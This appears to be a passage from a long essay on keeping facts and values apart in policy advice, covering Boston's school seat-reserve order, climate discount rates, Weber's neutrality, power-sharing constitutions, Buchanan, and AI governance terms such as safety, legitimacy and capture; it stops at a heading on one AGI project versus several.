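When a school fills its reserved seats first, they go to local children who would have got in anyway. *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) uses a version with 100 applicants of each kind and reaches the same three results.

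Boston filled the reserved seats first, apparently by accident. The city had adopted deferred acceptance in 2005. Under this procedure, each child applies to their favourite school, which provisionally holds the applicants with the best claims. Rejected children apply to their next choice, and a school may replace a child it was holding with one who has a better claim. Sönmez, who worked on the case, explains that the city's programmers handled the 50–50 split by treating each school as two half-sized schools, one with walk-zone priority and one without. Families ranked schools without knowing about the halves, so the program needed a rule for which half each child would try first. The programmers chose the walk-zone half for everyone.

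To measure the effect, Dur and colleagues took the rankings that families submitted between 2009 and 2012 and ran the assignment again under other rules, with the same lottery numbers. Under deferred acceptance a family can't gain by misreporting its preferences, so they could reasonably assume that families would have submitted the same rankings under each rule. The table gives the share of applicants who were assigned to a walk-zone school. K1 and K2 are the two kindergarten years.

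| Rule | K1 | K2 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 46.2% | 47.2% | 39.1% |
| Priority for half the seats, reserved seats first | 46.6% | 47.6% | 39.6% |
| Boston's actual system | 47.2% | 48.5% | 39.7% |
| Priority for half the seats, open seats first | 54.8% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| Priority for all seats | 57.4% | 56.5% | 44.5% |

In K1, going from no walk-zone priority to full priority would have sent 938 more children to walk-zone schools. Keeping the 50–50 split but filling the open seats first would have sent 691 more, almost three-quarters as many. The proportion was about the same in K2 and about two-thirds in grade 6. Boston's system gave local children roughly what they would have got if 5 to 10% of seats had been reserved for them and the open seats had been filled first.

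With a single lottery, the local children left over after the reserved seats are filled all have bad numbers. Dur and colleagues tried a separate lottery for the open seats, but the K1 share rose only from 46.6% to 48.4%, because filling the reserved seats first had already removed many local applicants from the pool. They also proved that, at any one school, moving a reserved seat later in the order never reduces the number of local children admitted. Across a whole city the total can fall in specially constructed cases, but in Boston it rose.

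The finding changed the debate but did not settle it. Neighbourhood-school advocates were angry and wanted the city to correct the order. Supporters of wider choice wanted to keep the order or abolish the reserve. As a compromise, the school department suggested filling half of the reserved seats, then the open seats, then the remaining reserved seats. An advisory committee preferred to leave the priority alone until after further study. Two of the researchers, Pathak and Sönmez, then testified to the school committee that the city had misled parents by mistake, but would be misleading them deliberately if it continued.

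In March 2013, Superintendent Carol Johnson recommended dropping walk-zone priority, and the school committee agreed. She argued that the priority did not help students attend schools closer to home, and that the city's new assignment plan had to be honest and transparent from the start. That plan already limited each family to a list of schools based on its address. Ending the priority by itself changed few children's assignments, since only 3% of K1 applicants would have had a different result without it. The city therefore gave up the official policy while keeping roughly its existing effect. It could instead have kept the policy and changed the effect, and the simulations could not show which choice was better. The two sides learned the same fact and still wanted different things, although Friedman expected agreement on predictions to remove most policy disagreements.

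### Hitzig's normative gap

Hitzig draws a broader worry from economists' work on Boston's schools. Political philosophers distinguish ideal theory, which works out principles for a just society whose members follow them, from non-ideal theory, which deals with what to do in a society that is already unjust. She argues that a mechanism can put an elaborate ideal theory of justice into effect, opening a "normative gap" between the policymakers' goals and the design's objectives. This may also leave people with fewer ways to criticise the policy on moral grounds, because a political question has come to look technical.

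San Francisco provides some evidence for this. For *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) interviewed parents there and read the school district's policy documents. Following Hitzig, they argue that matching algorithms, by concentrating on satisfying families' rankings, assume a principle of equal opportunity that a district may not share. San Francisco introduced such an algorithm in 2011 to promote diverse classrooms and fair access to good schools. But families' rankings were divided by race and income, so the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which parents can't ask for by ranking existing schools.

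Parents and officials did eventually object, and in 2018, after the algorithm had run for seven years, the district voted to redesign the system.

Boston's walk zones fit Hitzig's account less neatly. No theory of justice recommends a reserve that does nothing, and this one did nothing because of a programming choice. But the case does support her concern about criticism. Parents could attack or defend the 50% figure at public meetings, but hardly anyone knew that the order of filling seats mattered, so hardly anyone could object to it. Dur and colleagues knew of no debate about school choice policy in which the order had come up before they raised it.

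### Whose aims does a minimalist serve?

Sönmez offers minimalist market design as a way of avoiding the normative gap. A designer finds out what an institution is for, works out which of its rules defeat that purpose, and changes only those rules. He compares this to a surgeon operating on the source of a problem. Outsiders seldom understand what every part of an old institution does, so they are less likely to break something if they change less. Officials are also more likely to accept a reform that looks like what they already have. In Boston, the minimalist repair was to fill the open seats first and leave everything else unchanged.

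Sönmez argues that no gap arises if only one mechanism meets the stakeholders' goals. If several do, he wants designers to show policymakers a representative list of minimal changes and to maintain Li's informed neutrality among reasonable moral views.

This answer works best when somebody has stated the goals precisely, and nobody in Boston had. In a 1999 memo, the superintendent wrote that half of the seats at a school were subject to walk-zone preference and the rest were "open to students outside the walk zone". Both orders fit that description. Sönmez concludes that the city meant the open seats to come first, and he has a good argument, since a reserve with no effect would have been a strange compromise. However, Dur and colleagues acknowledge that people did not understand the order's role when they made the compromise. The committee can't have chosen between admitting 50 and 75 local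 children in the example above if it didn't know it faced that choice. It might have preferred something in between, such as the order the school department later proposed.

It is also unclear whose aims should count. Sönmez mentions decision-makers, the people who run the system, and other stakeholders. In 2013 these groups disagreed, and the mayor had called for placing more children close to home. Sönmez and Pathak appealed to the policy the school committee had approved in 1999. That policy had a better democratic claim than an outcome the programmers had produced by accident, but a parent could reasonably ask why a compromise made fourteen years earlier should bind the city.

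Sönmez concedes that his approach is conservative and may be wrong where an institution's mission has serious flaws. He also warns that a minimal reform can carry over improper aims hidden in the old rules. To expose these aims, he proposes describing every design that meets the legitimate ones. Conservatism seems a sensible default for an uninvited adviser who knows less than the officials, but it favours people who are content with an institution's aims over people who object to them. San Francisco parents who wanted better schools nearby, for example, would have gained little from a designer who repaired only the assignment rules.

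### Discounting the future

In climate economics, everybody knew that the setting mattered, and the dispute was about whether choosing it was a scientific question. Most of the harm from today's emissions will fall on people in the distant future, while the cost of cutting emissions falls now. To compare the two, economists shrink future sums by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. This percentage is the social discount rate, and the usual formula for it, which goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, is

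*r* = δ + *ηg*

- δ (delta) is the rate at which well-being counts for less merely because it comes later.
- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
- *η* (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses importance as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a dollar for someone twice as rich counts half as much, and if *η* is 2 it counts a quarter as much.

A dollar of damage in the next century counts for less in the formula because it comes later and because the people who suffer it will probably be richer than we are. The growth rate *g* is a forecast, but δ is a value judgement, and so is *η* when economists use it to weigh one person's gains against another's.

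The British economist Nicholas Stern led a review of climate change for the UK government, published in 2006. He used δ = 0.1%, *η* = 1 and *g* = 1.3%, so his discount rate was 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. He thought a person's date of birth should not affect how much their well-being counts, and he included the 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive to receive the benefits. The American economist William Nordhaus, a leading critic of the review, used δ = 1.5%, *η* = 2 and *g* = 2%, which gives a rate of 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5%.

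At Stern's rate of 1.4%, a million dollars of damage 100 years from now is worth 1,000,000 / 1.014¹⁰⁰, or about $249,000 today. At Nordhaus's rate of 5.5%, it is worth 1,000,000 / 1.055¹⁰⁰, or about $4,730. The damage therefore counts for about 53 times as much at Stern's rate. If a government could prevent it by spending $50,000 now, the spending would be justified at Stern's rate but not at Nordhaus's.

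Changing Nordhaus's numbers into Stern's a step at a time shows where the gap comes from:

| Inputs | Rate | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's inputs | 5.5% | $4,730 |
| Stern's δ, the rest from Nordhaus | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Stern's *g*, the rest from Nordhaus | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Stern's *η*, the rest from Nordhaus | 3.5% | $32,100 |
| Stern's δ and *η*, Nordhaus's *g* | 2.1% | $125,000 |
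| Stern's inputs | 1.4% | $249,000 |

Adopting both of Stern's value judgements while keeping Nordhaus's growth forecast raises the figure about 26-fold, and switching to Stern's forecast then doubles it. But if *η* is 2, the same change of forecast almost quadruples the figure, as the third row shows. The effect of a disagreement about growth therefore depends partly on a value judgement, so nobody can cleanly divide the 53-fold gap into a factual share and a moral share.

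### Reading the rate off the market

Economists have two ways of choosing the rate, and they still use the names that Kenneth Arrow and his coauthors gave them in a chapter of a 1996 international climate assessment. In the prescriptive approach, which Stern took, the analyst argues for δ and *η* on ethical grounds. In the descriptive approach, which Nordhaus took, the analyst chooses them so that the resulting rate matches the returns people actually get on their investments.

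The argument for the descriptive approach is strong. If the government invested that $50,000 at 5.5% for a century, it would have about $10.6 million, more than ten times the damage it could have prevented, so future people would be better off with the money. The approach also seems to keep economists from imposing their own moral views, since they base the rate on what savers and investors do.

But the fund helps only if somebody sets it up, nobody spends it for 100 years, and it reaches the people who suffer the damage. If a government declines to cut emissions and spends the $50,000 on something else, those people get no compensation. The analyst must also decide which return to use, because shares have historically earned much more than safe government bonds.

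A market return does not tell us how much future people's losses ought to count. It depends on how people now alive trade off earlier and later consumption, mostly within their own lives and families. Richer people influence it more because they invest more, and people who will be born in 2100 have no influence on it. An economist who uses this rate to decide how much harm to do to them is making a value judgement that the living may decide how much that harm counts. That judgement might be defensible, for example on the ground that a democratic government should follow its citizens' preferences, but the defence would have to be a moral one. Nordhaus could fairly reply that he was looking for efficient policies given how people save, and was not endorsing the way they share income with later generations. If so, his recommendation is conditional on how people save, and readers who see only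 the words "optimal policy" may miss that.

Market rates don't determine δ and *η* separately. With 2% growth, Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% and *η* of 2 produce a rate of 5.5%, but so do a δ of 0.1% and an *η* of 2.7. An analyst could therefore match the market rate without discounting future people's well-being any more than Stern did.

Stern's choice has problems too. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, pointed out that the same two numbers can imply very high saving. In a simple model without technical progress, the best share of income to save is (*r* − δ)/(*ηr*), where *r* is now the return on investment. With a return of 4%, Stern's numbers give (4 − 0.1)/(1 × 4), or 97.5%. Hardly anyone believes that people today should live on a fortieth of their income for the sake of their descendants. Technical progress lowers the figure a good deal, so this doesn't refute Stern, but it does give people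 who liked his numbers a reason to reconsider *η*. It also shows that analysis can challenge a value judgement by working out what else it implies.

### Varying the setting

Both cases suggest a test for settings that look technical. The analyst changes the setting, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether different people gain or lose. If they do, the analyst should report the setting to decision-makers as a choice.

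In 2014 San Francisco's school district was considering a proposal to give local students priority over students from underserved neighbourhoods. Robertson and Salehi describe how Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, simulated the change and showed officials that it would make access to good schools less fair. The result influenced the officials' decision to reject the proposal. Ostrovsky and Pathak (2024), in *Working Group Report*, say that market designers now routinely simulate changes to a market before anyone adopts them.

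A setting can change the result without being a value choice. A fresh lottery draw changes which children get in, but it doesn't systematically favour one kind of child. Dur and colleagues repeated their calculations with 500 different draws and got nearly the same averages, so a city can treat the draw as chance. The growth forecast in the discounting formula changes the result a great deal, but evidence can in principle show which forecast was right. An analyst should report the forecast as an uncertain estimate with a range, and label only δ, η and the decision to follow the market as value choices.

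Analysts also can't vary settings they haven't thought of. In Boston the researchers looked for an explanation because the results seemed wrong, and if the reserve had failed less completely they might never have looked. Officials who understand a setting can use it without drawing attention. According to Sönmez, after the 2017 Buy American and Hire American executive order, US officials reversed the order in which they processed two categories of skilled-worker visas.

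Publishing the setting may not be enough, because people tend to misread it. *Reversing Reserves* (Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez, 2020) found that people who ignore the processing order can't tell a reserve that adds places for a group from one that only guarantees a minimum the group may already have reached. A parent who read that Boston filled the walk-zone seats first would probably have thought this helped local children. The parent would have needed to compare the results under both orders, 46.6% and 54.8%, to see that it hurt them.

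## How political scientists draw the line

Boston's parents could have judged the seat order if somebody had shown them the results under both orders. The German sociologist Max Weber, on whom Robbins drew, thought social scientists could offer this kind of help to anyone choosing a policy, and he tried to specify its limits.

### What Weber thought a scientist could offer

In 1904 Weber became a co-editor of a journal that published research on social conditions and criticised legislation. His essay *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* explained how one journal could honestly do both.

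Suppose a minister wants to stop AI developers from rushing their safety tests to beat each other, and plans to merge the developers. On the account Max Weber gave in *Science as a Vocation*, his 1917 Munich lecture, a researcher can tell the minister whether a merger would end the race and what else would be needed to end it. If new developers kept appearing, the government would also have to ban them, which the minister might be unwilling to do. Weber called this a choice between the end and the inevitable means, and said that a teacher can do no more than confront people with it.

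The researcher can also describe side effects, such as the influence that the project's leaders might gain over the army, so that the minister sees how pursuing the aim could harm other things people value. And the researcher can look for contradictions the minister may not have noticed. For example, if the minister has promised voters a choice of competing AI suppliers, the merger conflicts with that promise. The minister then has to weigh these considerations, because an empirical science, as Weber wrote in the earlier essay, "cannot tell anyone what he should do".

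In the lecture he said that a useful teacher's main task is to make students recognise "inconvenient" facts, those awkward for their own party's opinions, and that there were such facts for his opinions too. He also thought that pretending to "let the facts speak for themselves" was the most unfair way to push a political position. The campaigner who lists only the occasions when competition made AI less safe is doing this.

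Weber did not think that compromise made a view more scientific. A proposal for three AI projects is no more objective than a proposal for one or a dozen, although a legislature may be more likely to pass it.

Max Weber's hardest case was the syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. A researcher can show him that his strikes will fail and provoke a reaction that leaves workers worse off. If he strikes to improve their conditions, this ought to change his mind. But if he strikes to keep alive a conviction he holds sacred, the forecast has no bearing on his aim. The researcher needs to find out what the syndicalist wants before calling his strikes pointless.

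Weber also wanted politics kept out of the lecture hall because students had to attend and could not answer back. That reason doesn't apply to advising a minister, who can argue with the adviser or ignore them. But his minimum requirement still applies. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, he allowed writers to mix facts and evaluations, even in the same sentence, as long as readers can tell which is which.

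Weber also believed that people's deepest values conflict in ways no science can resolve. Readers can reject that belief and still accept his distinction between facts and evaluations. Keynes thought ethics was a science but still separated it from positive economics, and Weber noted that the distinction did not depend on his theory of values.

### Value-free conclusions, value-laden topics

Critics often object that values influence which subject a researcher picks. Weber agreed, and was exasperated that people took this for an objection. His own journal's regular contributors studied labour conditions because they wanted to protect workers. He called this connection between a topic and the researcher's values "value-relevance", and thought that without it researchers would have no reason to study one thing rather than another.

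Weber required conclusions to be neutral. He wrote that a sound proof in social science must convince even a reader in China who shares none of the author's ideals. Such a reader may not care about German factory workers, but should still be able to accept a finding about how shorter hours affected their health.

Unusual values can even help a scholar. A German jurist said he would not accept an anarchist as a teacher of law, because anarchists deny that law is valid. Weber replied that an anarchist might notice assumptions that every other legal scholar takes for granted.

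Hammersley (2017) reports that social scientists now widely reject Weber's ideal of value neutrality, and argues that most of their reasons rest on misreadings. One common misreading confuses a study's topic with its conclusions. A real difficulty, though, is that neutral studies can still add up to a lopsided literature. If a hundred researchers study whether racing makes AI developers careless, and nobody studies how the head of a single project might abuse the position, every paper could meet Weber's standard while policymakers heard about only one of the dangers.

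### Lijphart and Horowitz on divided societies

Political scientists have had to apply this distinction when advising countries on their constitutions. Horowitz, in *Conciliatory Institutions and Constitutional Processes in Post-Conflict States*, gives a simple version of the problem. A society has two ethnic groups, the As with 60% of the population and the Bs with 40%. If everybody votes for their own group's party, the As will govern forever under ordinary majority rule.

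The political scientist Arend Lijphart recommends power-sharing, or "consociational" democracy, for divided societies. All the main groups sit in the cabinet, seats and civil service jobs go to groups in proportion to their size, each group can veto major decisions, and each runs its own cultural affairs. In *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (2004), Lijphart argued that experts help constitution-writers more with specific recommendations than with "a barrage of options". His recommendations include proportional representation with closed party lists, a parliamentary system, and a constitution that requires power-sharing in the cabinet.

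Donald Horowitz, an American scholar of law and politics, proposed a "centripetal" design instead. It keeps majority rule but rewards politicians who seek votes outside their own group. One tool is the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority, the candidate in last place drops out, and each ballot for that candidate passes to the voter's next choice.

Suppose the As split their votes between a radical party and a moderate one. All the As rank both A parties above the B party, and all the Bs prefer the moderate As to the radicals. Here are two constituencies with 100 voters each:

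| Constituency | Radical A party | Moderate A party | B party | Winner if most votes win | Winner under the alternative vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly A | 42 | 32 | 26 | Radical A party | Moderate A party, 58 to 42 |
| More mixed | 32 | 28 | 40 | B party | Radical A party, 60 to 40 |

In the constituency with mostly A voters, the B party drops out and its voters put the moderate ahead. The moderate wins because of B votes and so has a reason to look after B interests, as Horowitz expects. In the more mixed constituency, the moderate drops out and the radical wins, although a majority would have preferred the moderate to either rival.

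In *The Merits of Neo-Downsian Modeling of the Alternative Vote*, Fraenkel and Grofman argue against Horowitz that the alternative vote can produce moderate or polarised results, and that real elections will not always meet the conditions under which it favours moderates. Anyone who knows the voters' rankings can work out which result to expect, so this part of the dispute is about facts.

### What the record shows

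Horowitz's evidence against power-sharing comes from countries that tried it. In Cyprus, the Turkish minority used its vetoes so often that the Greek majority ended the 1960 arrangement within three years. Bosnia's 1995 constitution let ethnic leaders block new policies for more than a decade. After Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement, the government broke down repeatedly, moderate parties lost ground to extreme ones, and even the location of a hospital could become subject to ethnic bargaining. But Horowitz grants that, with a few exceptions, such arrangements have contained violence.

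Supporters of power-sharing draw the opposite lesson from Northern Ireland. *Consociational Theory, Northern Ireland's Conflict, and its Agreement* (2006) argues that power-sharing may be more realistic than trying to integrate the two communities, and that a broad coalition may be better than one with a bare majority.

Horowitz's own approach has had trouble too. *Ethnic Power Sharing* (Horowitz, 2014) describes how Malaysia's coalition of Malay, Chinese and Indian parties did well in the 1950s because its members needed each other's votes. Its Malay leaders then gradually redrew constituencies to give Malay voters more weight, and the minorities lost much of their influence.

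He also found that of 78 countries with a serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010, only about 20 adopted any form of power-sharing in central government, even under a broad definition that excluded only deals meant to be temporary and a few other kinds. Many of those arrangements never took effect or ended within three years. Nine were durable, and between four and six worked reasonably well.

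Countries that try power-sharing are not typical, so these numbers do not show that it fails. Horowitz himself explains that majorities accept minority guarantees only when they are temporarily weak, often after long periods of violence. A country with power-sharing may therefore be more violent than its neighbours because violence led to power-sharing. A study he cites, which found more ethnic violence in India during periods with power-sharing features, has the same problem. He concedes that too few countries have adopted a coherent version of either design to show which is better.

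Reilly and Reynolds conclude in *Electoral System and Conflict in Divided Societies* that no single electoral system is likely to be best for every divided society. The right choice depends on facts about the country, such as how intense the conflict is and whether the groups live apart. If so, Lijphart and Horowitz could each be right about different countries.

### Forecasts and weights

Lijphart and Horowitz both want ethnic groups to share power without fighting. Much of their disagreement therefore fits Friedman's description of people who share aims but differ in their predictions. But even with better predictions, some choices would still depend on values.

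| | Lijphart's side expects | Horowitz expects | Question of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Groups with a guaranteed share of government can settle their demands peacefully | Vetoes bring deadlock, which the majority resents and may try to end | How much deadlock is a lower risk of war worth? |
| Representation | Proportional elections give each group its own representatives | Politicians who need votes from other groups will attend to those groups' interests | Does a group have a claim to representatives of its own, even if others would serve it as well? |

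If every constituency looked like the one with mostly A voters, the alternative vote would give the moderate A party every seat. Proportional representation would give the B party 26 seats in 100. Some Bs would gladly give up those seats for a government that needs their votes. Others would find it humiliating to depend on the goodwill of As, however well the As behaved. No election study could show that these Bs were mistaken.

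The two sides also choose words that imply a value judgement. Horowitz describes the effect of vetoes as "immobilism". A Turkish Cypriot who feared domination might have described the same blocking of laws as the protection the constitution had promised.

Horowitz (2003), in *Electoral Systems and Their Goals*, lists six goals people may have for an electoral system: proportional results, legislators who answer to their constituents, durable governments, victory for the candidate who would beat each rival one-on-one, conciliation between groups, and minority members in office. Some of these conflict. For example, creating constituencies where a minority dominates puts more of its members in office, but also creates more constituencies whose legislators can ignore that minority. Horowitz warns that proportionality tends to crowd out the other goals because it is easy to measure. Kaminski (2026)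 traces the appeal of proportionality back to Aristotle's view that justice means sharing goods in proportion to merit, a value judgement that is easy to overlook in the arithmetic of seats and votes.

Lijphart's preference for specific advice does not break Weber's rule. Constitution-writers who must finish a draft in a few months may get little from a survey of thirty systems. His recommendations would be conditional if he stated the condition, which is roughly that the country puts peace and a fair share for each group ahead of decisive government. *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* instead claims that such groups' demands can be met "only by the establishment of power sharing". "Only" is a strong empirical claim, and it makes the choice look already settled by the facts.

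Reynolds (2005), who has advised several countries on their constitutions, compares the constitutional expert to a physician. Both have to work out what is wrong before recommending anything. The comparison is weaker on aims, because a patient usually wants to recover, whereas in a divided society, as Horowitz points out, majorities want majority rule and minorities want protection from it.

### Buchanan's answer: judge the rules

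The American economist James Buchanan thought advisers could avoid weighing results. In his 1986 Nobel lecture, *The Constitution of Economic Policy*, he credited the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell with the idea that economists should study the rules under which people make collective decisions and suggest better ones, rather than advise governments as if they worked for a benevolent despot. On this view, a result is acceptable if it comes from rules people have agreed to.

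In a 1959 article, Buchanan explained how an economist could propose a change without claiming to know what is good. The economist offers the proposal, including any compensation for the losers, as a guess that everyone could gain from it. The guess was right if everyone agrees, but if some people still refuse after a fair attempt at bargaining, it was wrong and the economist has to look for another proposal.

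Requiring unanimity for every law would let a single holdout block any of them. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock therefore applied the unanimity test to the choice of voting rules. The more votes a law needs to pass, the fewer people have to live with decisions they opposed, but the longer bargaining takes. People who can't tell whether they will usually be in the majority may all agree on a middle threshold, and then accept laws they dislike.

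Nigeria was one real case of such uncertainty. When it emerged from military rule in 1978, after pogroms, a civil war and a dozen years of dictatorship, no group knew which would be the next victim. The negotiators agreed that a presidential candidate would need support spread across two-thirds of the states to win. But Horowitz finds such uncertainty unusual, because negotiators generally think they can see which rules would favour their own group, and they bargain accordingly.

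A preference for procedures is also a value judgement, and so is a preference for unanimity. A unanimity rule protects whatever arrangement already exists, so it can support opposite arrangements depending on where people start. If several companies are developing advanced AI, any one of them can block a merger, but if a single project already exists, its leaders can block a proposal to break it up.

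Buchanan accepted that people have to begin from the present situation, because nobody has agreed on any other starting point. Someone who thinks the present distribution of power is unjust will not accept that starting point as neutral. They may also ask who gets to vote on the rules, since an AI project could endanger people in countries that had no part in the agreement. Buchanan's approach is still useful in practice, because an adviser who looks for terms that every party would accept may find a bargain nobody had considered, as the buyers and the seller did in the auction example.

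### Legitimacy: accepted, or deserving acceptance?

Weber's separation requires writers to keep description and evaluation apart, but many ordinary words combine them. His example was "adaptation", which he dropped because social scientists of his time used it both to explain why a society had certain customs and to praise those customs as appropriate. He pointed out that the few Native Americans who had lived near Salt Lake were as well adapted, in the biological sense, as the large Mormon settlements that came later. Someone could accept this and still admire the Mormons' achievements or prefer the older way of life.

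Philosophers use "thick term" for a word that both describes and evaluates. AI governance relies on several, including "legitimacy", which has two senses that writers often confuse. In the descriptive sense, an authority is legitimate if the people under it accept its right to rule. Weber used the word this way, and researchers can measure this kind of legitimacy by asking people or by watching whether they obey without threats. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate if it deserves that acceptance.

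Suppose 70% of a country's citizens tell a pollster that a national AI project has the right to set safety rules for everyone. The project would then have a good deal of legitimacy in the descriptive sense, even if it had won that support by hiding its accidents. Conversely, a court may lose public acceptance because it rightly ruled against a popular government.

The survey still matters to some normative arguments. Someone who believes that authority depends on the consent of the people under it can combine that premise, which does not come from the survey, with the 70% figure. They may also ask what the citizens knew when they answered.

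### Safety, power concentration and capture

In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), the American scientist William Lowrance defined a thing as safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. Engineers can estimate the chance that a dam will burst in a given year, but to call the dam safe they must also judge that this risk is acceptable. The people living below the dam may disagree with the people buying its electricity about that.

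People who work on "AI safety" also disagree about which harms the phrase covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it should cover every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They say many researchers would agree if asked, but in practice the field often treats only catastrophic risks from future systems as central, or models itself on safety engineering. This leaves work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation at the margins.

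Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be best to have, rather than claiming to have discovered what it really means. They favor a broad meaning because it would lead people to compare all efforts to reduce harm on their merits. This is a normative argument, and they present it as one. They also say the label matters because a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and who gets invited when governments discuss the subject. A researcher who cares mainly about extinction could accept all this and still want a narrower term for that risk, since grouping it with privacy does not show how to divide money between them.

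The definition of AI safety affects the argument over whether there should be one AI project or several. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count the private concentration of power and resources as an AI safety topic. Under a narrower definition that leaves it out, a supporter of a single project can say that it gives up some dispersal of power for more safety. Under theirs, concentrated power is itself a safety risk, so the supporter has to explain why one danger matters more than the other.

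"Power concentration" sounds more neutral than "safety", and part of it is easy to measure. Competition authorities often square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the results. If four AI developers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the computing power, the total is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A merger of all four would raise it to 10,000, the maximum. This measures the concentration of computing power, but not whether a court or a legislature can overrule the people who control the computers. Concentrated power is also not always bad. Most people would not want private armies to compete with the police. When a writer says that a project would "concentrate power", readers should ask over what, who could check it, and whether the writer is reporting a fact or criticising the project.

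The usual definition of "regulatory capture" includes a value judgement. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) defines it roughly as an industry's success in repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Researchers can count how many officials later take jobs in the industry, or how often a draft rule changes after companies submit public comments. To call the result capture, they also need a view of what the public interest required. An agency that accepts a company's request may have given in to pressure, or the company may have had the better argument.

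### Putnam's objection

The philosopher Hilary Putnam doubted that anyone can split such words into a factual part and an evaluative part without losing something. His main example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) was "cruel". A historian who calls an emperor cruel both describes and condemns him. Some philosophers, including Hare, hoped to separate the two, and Putnam challenged them to state the description without using "cruel" or a synonym. "Causes great pain" fails because surgeons caused great pain before anaesthetics and were not usually cruel. It also misses cruelty that causes no obvious pain, such as deliberately leading a gifted young person into habits that will waste their talent. To apply the word correctly to new cases, a person needs to understand what is bad about cruelty.

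Counting officials who later took industry jobs is an imperfect way to measure regulatory capture. The count will include honest engineers who changed employer and miss an agency whose staff sincerely came to share the industry's views without being offered jobs. Each additional measure identifies some of the missed cases, but researchers choose it because they already understand what capture is and why it is bad.

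A researcher can reply by publishing the measure without giving a verdict. For example, they could report that 40% of an agency's senior officials had moved to companies they once regulated, and let readers decide whether the agency was captured. Readers who think this is the wrong measure can ask for a different one. Li's informed neutrality depends on something similar when designers offer several definitions of fairness.

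Putnam seems right that the measure is not the whole concept, but the reply doesn't depend on its being so. He objected to the belief that every statement is cleanly either factual or evaluative, not to distinguishing facts from values for particular purposes. But the reply fails if the researcher puts the verdict back in the title. Reporting a "capture index" of 40 implies a judgement that is absent from the statement that 40% of senior officials later joined the industry.

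### Two research agendas for global AI governance

Tallberg and colleagues set separate questions for the empirical and normative approaches to global AI governance. For the empirical approach, they propose asking in sequence what companies and campaign groups want, whether international bodies let them in, whether they take part when they can, and whether they change the resulting rules. This sequence is useful because a company might attend every meeting without changing the rules, in which case counting its visits would exaggerate its influence.

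For normative research, they concentrate on justice, meaning who owes what to whom, and democracy, meaning who has political power over whom. Each can apply to the way rules get made or to what the rules bring about:

| | Procedure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Do AI systems and the people who govern them treat like cases alike? | Which benefits and burdens of AI should people share, and what do they owe workers who lose their jobs to it? |
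| Democracy | Must the affected public have a say, directly or through representatives? | Do decision-makers answer for what they do and respond to what people want? |

Tallberg and colleagues think researchers have neglected just outcomes and democratic procedures. Most discussion of fairness has concerned biased algorithms, but an algorithm could treat every job applicant alike while automation left a whole region without work.

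Assessing existing rules takes both value judgement and empirical analysis. For example, a philosopher could first set out what democracy required of the process that produced the EU's AI Act, and an empirical researcher could then find out who took part and whose proposals survived. If they disagree about whether the process was democratic, working in this order helps them see whether they disagree about the standard or about what happened.

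### Dahl on rule by experts

Some people accept all these distinctions and still think that experts should make certain decisions, because the subject is too difficult for anyone else. Plato wanted philosophers to rule for this reason. The American political scientist Robert Dahl called the idea guardianship, and in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he tested it on the subject where it looked strongest. His argument, which he developed further in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), runs roughly as follows:

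1. Good decisions about nuclear weapons require technical judgement, about what the weapons and strategies would do, and moral judgement, about which ends and risks are acceptable.
2. Experts know more than other citizens about many of the technical questions.
3. Technical skill does not make a person better at moral judgement.
4. No other group has moral judgement so clearly superior that everyone else should hand the decisions over to it.
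5. So experts' knowledge gives them no right to make these decisions for everyone else.

The first premise is hard to deny. Whether a government should threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war depends partly on whether the threat would work and partly on whether making it is morally permissible. The second premise concedes a good deal to the experts, though Dahl pointed out that nuclear strategists relied on assumptions about how leaders would behave in a war nobody had ever fought.

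A defender of guardianship could attack the third premise by arguing that someone who has spent twenty years thinking about nuclear war has probably thought harder about its ethics than most voters. That may be true of some strategists, but their training does not ensure it, and working with such weapons every day might dull a person's sense of how terrible they are. Moral philosophers, who do train in ethics, seem better candidates for the fourth premise. Yet in the survey Li cites, they split almost evenly between consequentialism and deontology, so citizens who wanted to obey the moral experts would not know which ones to obey.

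The conclusion removes one argument for letting experts rule, but it does not show that voters would decide well. Dahl based his case for democracy on separate premises, including that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration and that adults are generally the best judges of their own interests. He did not object to citizens delegating decisions, as patients do when they follow a doctor's advice. But patients can ask for a second opinion or refuse treatment, and he feared that citizens had lost this kind of control over nuclear weapons.

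With AI, the second premise is weaker. Physicists could at least test a bomb and measure the explosion, whereas experts on advanced AI disagree about the basic dangers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A government that wanted to hand AI policy to the experts would first have to choose among them, and it could not leave that choice to the experts.

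People's values affect how much a technical dispute matters to their decision. Suppose some experts think that merging the leading AI developers would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, while others think it would lower it by 1. Without knowing which experts are right, a citizen who would accept a single powerful project for any reduction above half a point can support the merger, and one who would demand a reduction of 15 points can oppose it. Only people whose threshold lies between 1 and 10 points need the experts to settle the dispute, or need a way to decide before they do.

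## One AGI project or several: sorting the claims

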